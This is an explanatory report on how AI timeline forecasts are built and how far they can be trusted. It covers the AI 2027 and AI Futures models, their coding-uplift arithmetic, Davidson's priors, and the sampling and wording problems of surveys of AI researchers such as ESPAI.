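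METR had only 11 data points, too few to show which curve the trend followed. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to these points. Both fitted well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that were defensible on the same data. The earliest reached Lifland's threshold in 2026, and at least one never reached it. Most still reached it within about ten years, since most assumed the trend would continue.

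Some of the faults were in how the team presented the model. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand, which differed considerably from the fitted ones. Alexander and Kokotajlo had also publicized a graph of the *AI 2027* forecast that didn't come from the model. titotal also ran the model backward and found that it made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's estimate of the speedup from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

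Lifland replied below the article for himself and Kokotajlo. They gave titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve. They still thought a model should include important effects that nobody has been able to measure, and that forecasters should adjust its inputs by intuition. They have a point, because leaving out AI's effect on AI research amounts to assuming it is zero. Lifland also called the model the best available and invited others to improve on it. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, another commentator welcomed the critique but thought titotal had sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

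titotal showed that the model's dates depended heavily on choices that the data couldn't settle. This is a reason to widen the forecast, but not to expect AGI later, because the same data also allow very early dates.

Lifland had already begun revising the model. The June 2025 version treated the 10% as uncertain, and its two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, each about two years later than before. It still gave a 25% to 40% chance of the superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027. In July, Lifland moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

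### From time horizons to coding uplift

The team published a new model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a step toward AGI, which the team defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

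The new model still relied on METR's time horizons. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change partly to new METR data, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he required from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings his date forward by about six months.

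Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead therefore added two other ways to set the threshold. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 2x means that engineers work twice as fast as they would without AI.

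Before describing the full version, the AI Futures Project team sets out a simple model with three inputs: the present uplift u₀, the uplift U at which the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time D. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds. After a time t,

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Setting u(t) equal to U and solving for t gives

t = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

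Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a threshold of 20x and a doubling time of 5 months. The part of the uplift above the 1x baseline must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

The 2x figure is a judgment based on conflicting evidence. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04x and 1.2x. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought that people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. The table shows what each figure implies for a threshold of 20x.

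| Present uplift | Source | Doublings needed | Wait if D is 5 months | Wait if D is 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of the METR study | 8.9 | 3.7 years (spring 2030) | 2.6 years (March 2029) |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt | 4.8 | 2.0 years (August 2028) | 1.4 years (January 2028) |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 1.8 years (May 2028) | 1.2 years (November 2027) |
| 4x | Anthropic survey | 2.7 | 1.1 years (September 2027) | 0.8 years (May 2027) |

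Assuming a present uplift of 1.04x instead of 2x adds 4.6 doublings, or almost two years, to the forecast, and assuming 4x removes 1.6 doublings, or eight months. The forecast therefore varies by more than two and a half years, although all four figures are supposed to describe the present. The formula is most sensitive when uplift is close to 1x, because a small error in the uplift is then a large proportional error in the part that AI adds. Even within the METR study's range of 1.04x to 1.2x, the forecast varies by almost a year.

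The threshold matters less because the formula depends on its logarithm, so it would have to be wrong by a large factor to move the date much. The full model's median threshold is 32x instead of 20x, which adds less than four months at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

The forecast wait is proportional to the doubling time, which comes partly from the same kind of survey as the 4x figure. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25x for one model and 4x for another about seven months later. The uplift above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so these forecasters' estimates are not independent.

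The team accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would distort the trend only if the overestimate had grown. That is reasonable for similar surveys, but these two differed. The 1.25x was the median answer from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, whereas the 4x was a geometric mean. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the first figure because that figure is so low. If it should have been 1.5x, the uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two.

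### Three methods with one set of judges

In the full uplift model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI also speeds up AI research, so the model gives earlier dates than the simple formula. According to figures that a reader copied from the AI Futures Project forecast pages, Kokotajlo's inputs gave a median of October 2027 for the Automated Coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

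The other new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. The team extends that relationship and judges how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Several readers doubted that revenue was a good guide to capability. Revenue can rise because more businesses buy the same product, or stay low because competitors with equally good models cut their prices.

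One reader also objected to using uplift, the amount AI speeds up programmers, to judge how close AI is to replacing them. If AI produces nothing without a programmer, a company can't fire its programmers, however much faster they work with it. Another reader answered that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift is a fair sign of how close it is to doing everything. The first reader's case is extreme, but it shows that the 20x threshold relies on an assumption. The Automated Coder is defined by how well AI would do without people, and the threshold assumes this can be inferred from how much faster engineers work with AI.

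The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

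Kokotajlo also made a rougher check against the original story. *AI 2027* had the Automated Coder arriving at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. The team estimated that real progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. At 75% of the story's speed, the 1.75 years becomes 2.3, and the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. He moved his forecast one month earlier because of this check.

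The others made larger adjustments to the model's results. Lifland chose a later date for the Automated Coder to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that, beyond the explicit inputs, the biggest difference between him and Kokotajlo was probably "pure vibes". When they extrapolated from today's coding agents, Kokotajlo leaned towards 2027 or 2028 and Lifland towards a later date.

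Kokotajlo has some record of good short-term judgment. He placed 41st of 413 in a 2025 forecasting survey, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026).

In the August update, the team also clarified that its dates are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. A reader who expects such a slowdown would need to add time to them. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, and some of the authors were already making the same assumption.

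### How the authors' medians moved

The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI. Most of the figures come from the AI Futures Project's history of their forecasts. The April 2026 figures are based on the team's reported shift of about a year and a half. A reader copied Kokotajlo's August figure from the forecast pages.

| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
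|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Little changed |

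Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their medians to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026, but their previous large changes came at different times. Lifland's median moved almost 30 years earlier between 2021 and the end of 2024. He attributes the changes to faster progress than he had expected, to early results from the timelines model and, in mid-2024, at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Kokotajlo made his largest change before then, moving his median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020.

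The oldest figures are approximate. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040, and the team later guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. His 2030 figure from late 2020 referred to a "point of no return", which isn't necessarily the arrival of AGI. Some of the early movement in the forecasts may therefore come from changes in the event being forecast.

In January 2026, articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. Several exaggerated the change by comparing 2027, the year he had considered most likely, with a later date that the new model gave when every input was set to its median. Some also mistook the website's default forecast, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's. Compared like for like, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030, and he reversed most of that change over the next seven months.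 The August post was still the latest timelines update on the AI Futures Project blog in late November 2026.

### The case for a longer wait

Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize, a company that makes AI training environments. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress toward human-level AI.

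Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, has argued in detail for long timelines. In 2025 he expected that AI would not be able to do all remote work until around 2045. Part of his argument is that benchmarks mostly test short, self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, while a job also requires people to keep track of a project for months, notice what matters and recover from their own mistakes. Skills that people find effortless have often been the hardest to automate, so he expects more obstacles to appear as AI companies remove the known ones.

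Events in 2026 weakened part of this argument. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large software projects, so the length of a task is less of an obstacle than it was. But this applies to projects that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check, and much of the work in other jobs is different. It gives a little under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from the author's earlier estimate of around 15%. In a 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarized, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of the same event by the same date.

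Erdil also doubts that automated coders would speed up AI research much, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as code. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project's time and running experiments takes 60%. If AI makes the coding 20 times faster, the project still takes 62% of the original time, a speedup of only 1.6x. Even instant coding would give less than 1.7x. These proportions are invented, and AI might also help researchers choose better experiments and run fewer of them. But a forecaster who reasons this way could accept a date of 2028 for the Automated Coder and still expect AGI much later.

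The AI Futures Model includes computing power as an input. In August, the team also began to account for the time needed to train a new model before an improved method can take effect. This somewhat slowed the forecast progress after the Automated Coder, bringing it closer to Erdil's view. The dispute is now largely about how much coders and researchers can achieve with limited computing power, which nobody has yet been able to observe with fully automated coders.

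### A forecast without benchmarks

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors, which he wrote for what is now Coefficient Giving, ignores benchmarks and so avoids the dispute about them. He asks what someone could reasonably expect if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

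Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past successes and failures. In its simplest form, the rule treats each year as one attempt to build AGI, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. Davidson's more general version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/X. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

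P = m / (X + n + m − 1)

Davidson counted 64 years of failure, with 16 years left until the end of 2036. Laplace's original rule sets X to 2, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by then. But this implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in the field's first year, which Davidson considers far too high. He prefers values of X between 100 and 1,000, based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies. An X of 100 gives 9%, 300 gives 4% and 1,000 gives about 1%.

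Counting calendar years ignores the growth of the field, so Davidson also measured attempts by researchers' working time and by computing power. Both were growing fast, which meant many more attempts before 2036 and raised his central estimate to 8% with researchers' time and 15% with computing power. He gave each of the three measures an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. This produced his overall estimate of 8%. Varying the first-year chances, starting dates and weights produced the range from 1% to 18%.

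Davidson's 8% is compatible with Kokotajlo's much higher probability because Davidson left out most of the evidence that Kokotajlo relies on. Davidson offered the figure as a starting point for readers to adjust for other evidence, and that adjustment would now have to be large. At the end of 2026, the calendar-year formula with an X of 300 gives a 2.6% chance for the following ten years, and it would give the same answer even if AI hadn't improved since 2021.

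Davidson's report went through more visible checking than the *AI 2027* model. Three academics reviewed it, and its appendix links to their reviews. Another person checked the calculations and built a tool that let readers try their own inputs. The *AI 2027* team said that hundreds of people had reviewed its story, though some had seen only parts of it, and titotal found the problems in the model after the story was widely known. Outside reviewers can catch errors in a calculation, but they can't supply a correct value for X. Davidson chose it by analogy, and it affects his result more than any other input.

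## How surveys of AI researchers are run

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson each chose the inputs that most affected their forecast dates. A survey collects judgments from hundreds or thousands of people, so one person's hunch has little effect on the result. The organizers still decide whom to invite and what to ask, and they can only use answers from the people who reply.

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the group has not published the 2024 results. Grace wrote in July 2025 that they "should be out soon", in a forum thread by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed them as coming soon. The newest published answers therefore date from October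 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4 and almost a year before the first reasoning models.

### From a list of authors to a set of answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. The team started with everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues: five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. That gave about 21,800 names. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Because the selection rule is public and mechanical, the organizers couldn't favor people they agreed with. But it leaves out anyone who published nothing at those venues that year, including people at AI companies whose work stays internal.

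AI Impacts first tested whether payment would raise the response rate for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It drew two random groups of 1,003 people and offered one group $50 and the other nothing. The group offered payment replied at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It announced the survey in advance, sent most of the invitations on October 15, followed up with four reminders and closed the survey on October 24.

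The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because mentioning it might have made people who worry about AI more likely to take part. But it included some of the organizers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more.

Most of the questions came from the 2016 survey with little or no change. The team tested new questions by having people think aloud as they answered, to see whether they understood them as intended.

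The survey took about 16 minutes, which was too short for anyone to answer every question, so the software gave each person a random selection. For example, each respondent estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, which produced around 250 answers per task. The software also randomly chose whether to ask each respondent how likely an event was by a given year, or by what year it would reach a given probability. Because the questions were assigned at random, the people who answered each one are a fair sample of all the respondents.

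For the two questions about human-level AI, Grace and her colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work in which being human matters for its own sake, such as serving on a jury. For the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), they also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the estimated dates don't account for events such as a devastating war.

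Each answer consisted of three pairs, each with a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's three pairs and then averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgment calls.

### Dates from three surveys

The table shows the combined forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

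| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 counts include some invalid answers. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 estimate for FAOL as 2136 in their text but 2138 in an appendix. HLMI and FAOL sound like nearly the same event, but the 2023 estimates for them are about 70 years apart. That gap may be largely due to how the questions were asked.

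The median year for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38. Without new evidence the median would have moved later, so the 2022 respondents probably expected faster progress than the 2016 respondents had. Over the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the median moved 13 years earlier.

A change in who received invitations can't explain that jump. In 2022, the team invited a random half of the researchers who had published at only two of the six venues, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part. But in 2023, researchers from those two conferences gave a date for HLMI within about three months of everyone else's. Chance is also unlikely to explain the jump. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average date for a 50% chance of HLMI, with extreme answers trimmed, moved 12.5 years earlier between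 the two surveys, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years.

Researchers' dates moved that far in 14 months, so they may have moved a long way in the three years since. Other opinions seem to have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The samples and questions differ, so this comparison is loose, and it doesn't provide a newer date for HLMI.

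### Who answers

In 2023, 15% of the people with working addresses answered at least one question, for a total of 2,778. Grace considers this response rate typical or high for such a survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggested a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

She also compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had about 50% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. According to Grace, O'Donovan's team didn't make clear how they chose whom to invite, excluded about 20% of the completed surveys, and didn't report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Grace is judging a survey that competes with her own for attention, but the difference in response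 rates is large. The two surveys also had different aims. O'Donovan's team wanted to learn about researchers' attitudes, such as their views on which data AI companies should be allowed to use for training (Tech Brew, 2025).

A survey's response rate doesn't show how large its nonresponse bias is. If the 85% who didn't reply to ESPAI would have given the same dates on average as the 15% who did, there is no such bias. If they would have put HLMI ten years later, the combined date should be roughly eight and a half years later than the respondents' date.

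Grace and her colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see which groups had replied less often. They then checked whether respondents from those groups gave different answers.

| Group | How often they took part | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | No significant difference reported for HLMI dates |
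| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the overall rate | No significant difference for HLMI dates |
| People from Asia | 84% of the overall rate | Expected HLMI 11 years earlier |

People from Asia are underrepresented, which makes the combined date slightly too late. Those who took their first degree there made up 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and whose region was known. If they replied at 84% of the overall rate, they would be about 46% of everyone invited. Their forecast is 11 years earlier than that of the other respondents, so giving them seven more percentage points of the weight would bring the combined date forward by about ten months. This correction is rough, partly because the published paper's 84% refers to people in Asia, whereas Grace's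 FAQ applies it to people who studied there.

The shortage of women affects the estimated date even less. Only around one in ten of the researchers were women, but the difference the team reports between women and men is in how good or bad they expect the effects of HLMI to be. With more women, the survey would probably have shown slightly lower probabilities for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

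People in industry were the most underrepresented, and the evidence on whether this biased the results is mixed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical than researchers at frontier AI companies that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. If frontier researchers also expect HLMI sooner, ESPAI's date is later than a representative sample would have given. But 25 interviews are too few to establish how large the difference is, and "industry" in ESPAI covers many employers besides the frontier companies.

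The comparison by seniority is also weak. The team split respondents by citation count into four groups of about 60, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few years.

### What Grace's replies can settle

Most criticism of ESPAI has focused on its questions about risk. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Critics suspected this number came from an unusually worried minority. Many of Grace's replies in the FAQ therefore concern risk, but some also apply to the timeline estimates.

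Far fewer than 2,778 people answered most of the questions because each respondent was shown only a random selection of them. Some critics thought that many respondents had skipped questions, but on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped one.

Of those who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey, 95% reached the end. Grace works out what would happen if the people who left or skipped a question were those least worried about extinction. The true median would then fall between the 45th and 48th percentiles of the answers she has, where the answer is still 5%, so the missing answers did not raise the 2023 median. People who left early could have skewed the 2022 results more, because only 73% of respondents finished that survey.

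Questions about extinction are also unlikely to have made many people leave. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction came up only on the third.

Grace also has good evidence that the median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster didn't come from people who were already worried about AI. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median was still 5% among those who had thought little or very little about them.

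The dates could still be biased. A researcher who considers human-level AI a fantasy might delete an email about "the future of AI progress" without thinking about risk. If many did so, the survey's date for HLMI would be too early, and neither the low dropout rate nor the vague invitation would reveal it.

The only direct evidence about people who decline the survey because of their views comes from a link Grace added in 2024, which let people say why they didn't want to take it. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 responded. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions. They expected the research to help campaigns to slow AI down, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Grace says this might suggest that about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their views, though she doubts that the share is so high. The sample is too small and self-selected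 to establish how common such reasons are among other non-respondents.

Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see what difference it makes. If many more of them replied and their forecasts matched everyone else's, that would be good evidence that reluctance to respond doesn't skew the results, though the test would still miss people who wouldn't respond for any payment.

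Other critics suspected that the organizers wanted to please their funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace answers that much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce bias, and that funding for such work was easy to find. A better safeguard is that the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymized answers. In December 2024, AI Impacts also published a reanalysis with open-source code. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, but not whether people missing from the data would have answered differently.

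### An older survey that pursued its non-respondents

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried more directly to find out what non-respondents thought. They ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, about four years before the Transformer was introduced. The paper was posted to arXiv in August 2025, and some summaries have since presented it as new.

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, which they defined as AI that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. ESPAI's definition is stricter and requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

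| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

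Müller and Bostrom's overall response rate was twice ESPAI's, but their sample was worse. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. Participants in the AGI conferences, who were committed to the idea that AI research should aim for general intelligence, had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the replies. Their median was 2040, the same as the overall median, although the other three groups all gave years close to 2050.

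Müller and Bostrom also let people answer "never", but left those answers out of the medians. This made little difference to the median 50% date, since only seven people answered "never" for it. For the 90% date, 28 people did, and counting their answers as later than every stated year would probably have moved the median past 2075. ESPAI includes "never" answers by treating them as a very distant year.

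The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that the exercise was a waste of time. If other skeptics also refused, the survey's dates were too early.

To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did so. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, while the person from the philosophy conference gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected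 later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was very small. The check was also subject to non-response bias, since 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, and someone as opposed to the survey as Dreyfus would have been among the least likely to reply.

Earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom collected show how much the results depend on whom the organizers ask. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% said never, and another 41% said in more than 50 years. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference estimated a 50% chance that AI could do Nobel-level research by 2045. The questions and the audiences both differed, and neither audience was a random sample of AI researchers.

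### Experts in AI, but not in forecasting

If every researcher replied, a survey would accurately record what they think, but they could still be wrong. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't teach someone to estimate probabilities decades ahead or to predict investment, regulation and other influences on the pace of research.

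Some of the answers confirm that the task was difficult. About 200 respondents gave cumulative probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible, so the team discarded those answers. The valid answers varied so widely that most must be far from the truth, and they also changed with the wording of the question.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Grace and her colleagues reasonably cite this as evidence that enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample. But it also means that the 2047 date comes mostly from people who gave a quick answer to a question they had never studied closely.

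An average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate if some people guess too early and others too late, so that their errors cancel. Averaging doesn't correct an error that most of them share. AI researchers read many of the same papers and react to the same events, and the 13-year jump in their estimates after ChatGPT's launch suggests that their opinions can move together.

One of Grace's two reasons for surveying researchers anyway is that people often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. This is a good reason, because a survey is the right way to find out what researchers believe, but the survey doesn't show that their predicted dates are accurate.

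Grace's other reason is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate AI is already relying on a guess about how fast AI will develop. Where no trustworthy model exists, Grace thinks the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She treats the survey results as rough estimates that need more analysis before anyone acts on them. This is a reasonable argument for using researchers' guesses when nothing else is available. It is weaker when there are trained forecasters or a model with explicit inputs to consult, since those also provide informed guesses.

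One ESPAI estimate relies more on what researchers have seen themselves. The team asked respondents how long they had worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered in that time. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance, compared with 24 years when the team asked about HLMI directly. Most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, so a straight line probably gives too late a date for their own areas. But human-level performance in areas such as speech recognition doesn't imply that machines can do every task.

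Recent evidence suggests that knowledge of AI may help more than general forecasting skill in predicting AI progress, at least over short periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on other subjects, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

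## How question wording and averaging change a survey's date

The 2023 ESPAI's median years, from the same group of researchers, were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The dates differ mainly because of how AI Impacts asked the questions. They also depend on the rule for combining the answers of hundreds of researchers who disagree.

### Every task or every occupation

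In ESPAI's forecasts, FAOL arrives 69 years after HLMI, and in 2022 the gap was 104 years, although the two events should nearly coincide. ESPAI defines HLMI in terms of "every task" and FAOL in terms of "any occupation", and an occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, reads scans, operates and decides what to do when something goes wrong. Machines that can do every task can do all of those, so HLMI seems to imply FAOL, and FAOL should arrive at the same time or earlier.

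The organizers intended the two questions as different ways of asking about the same thing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, calls them "logically similar", and AI Impacts (2022) headed the job questions in its questionnaire "HLMI via jobs". The software randomly gave each respondent only one of the two questions, so no respondent gave contradictory dates, and the gap must come from the questions rather than from differences between the respondents.

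One difference is what people were asked just before the main question. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and gave dates for it. The most common choices were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in the sciences (77). The question about all occupations came next. Someone who has just written that machines won't replace mathematicians for 100 years can't consistently give an earlier date for every job. People in the HLMI group had no such reminder, and may have pictured more typical tasks.

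Asking about the hardest tasks as well could easily make a survey's date decades later. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid for. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years. In these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% takes another 25 years, as long as going from 21.5% to 90%.

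AI Impacts concluded from the 2016 survey that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. Among people who gave a probability for the next 20 years, the figure was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for automating all occupations. In 2023, the medians for the next 20 years were 30% and 2%.

Naming a last occupation can't fully explain the late dates, because respondents were already giving late dates before they named one. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away, but those who got the job questions put the automation of AI researchers 124 years away. For respondents who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. AI research is made up of tasks, so it can't take longer to automate than "every task". Merely picturing a particular job seems to make people give later dates. The combined forecast of those who had studied in Asia also had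 all occupations automated in 104 years, five years before AI researchers, which is impossible if AI research is an occupation.

The questions also differed in a condition, since AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume no major disruption to science. But such a disruption would have to be very likely to account for the gap. The HLMI group gave at least a 50% chance by 2051, assuming no disruption, while the FAOL group gave 20%. Let d be the chance of a major disruption before 2051. If the two groups otherwise agreed, the FAOL figure should be at least

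(1 − d) × 50%

For that to be as low as 20%, d must be at least 60%. Some researchers may be that pessimistic about the next few decades, but it is hard to believe that the average researcher is. The condition probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Some respondents may also have overlooked the instruction to judge feasibility, not adoption. In the LessWrong discussion *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a reader of the survey made this mistake, treating HLMI as a question of feasibility and FAOL as one of adoption. Even so, the reader expected FAOL to come only slightly after HLMI, delayed by high initial costs and legal limits.

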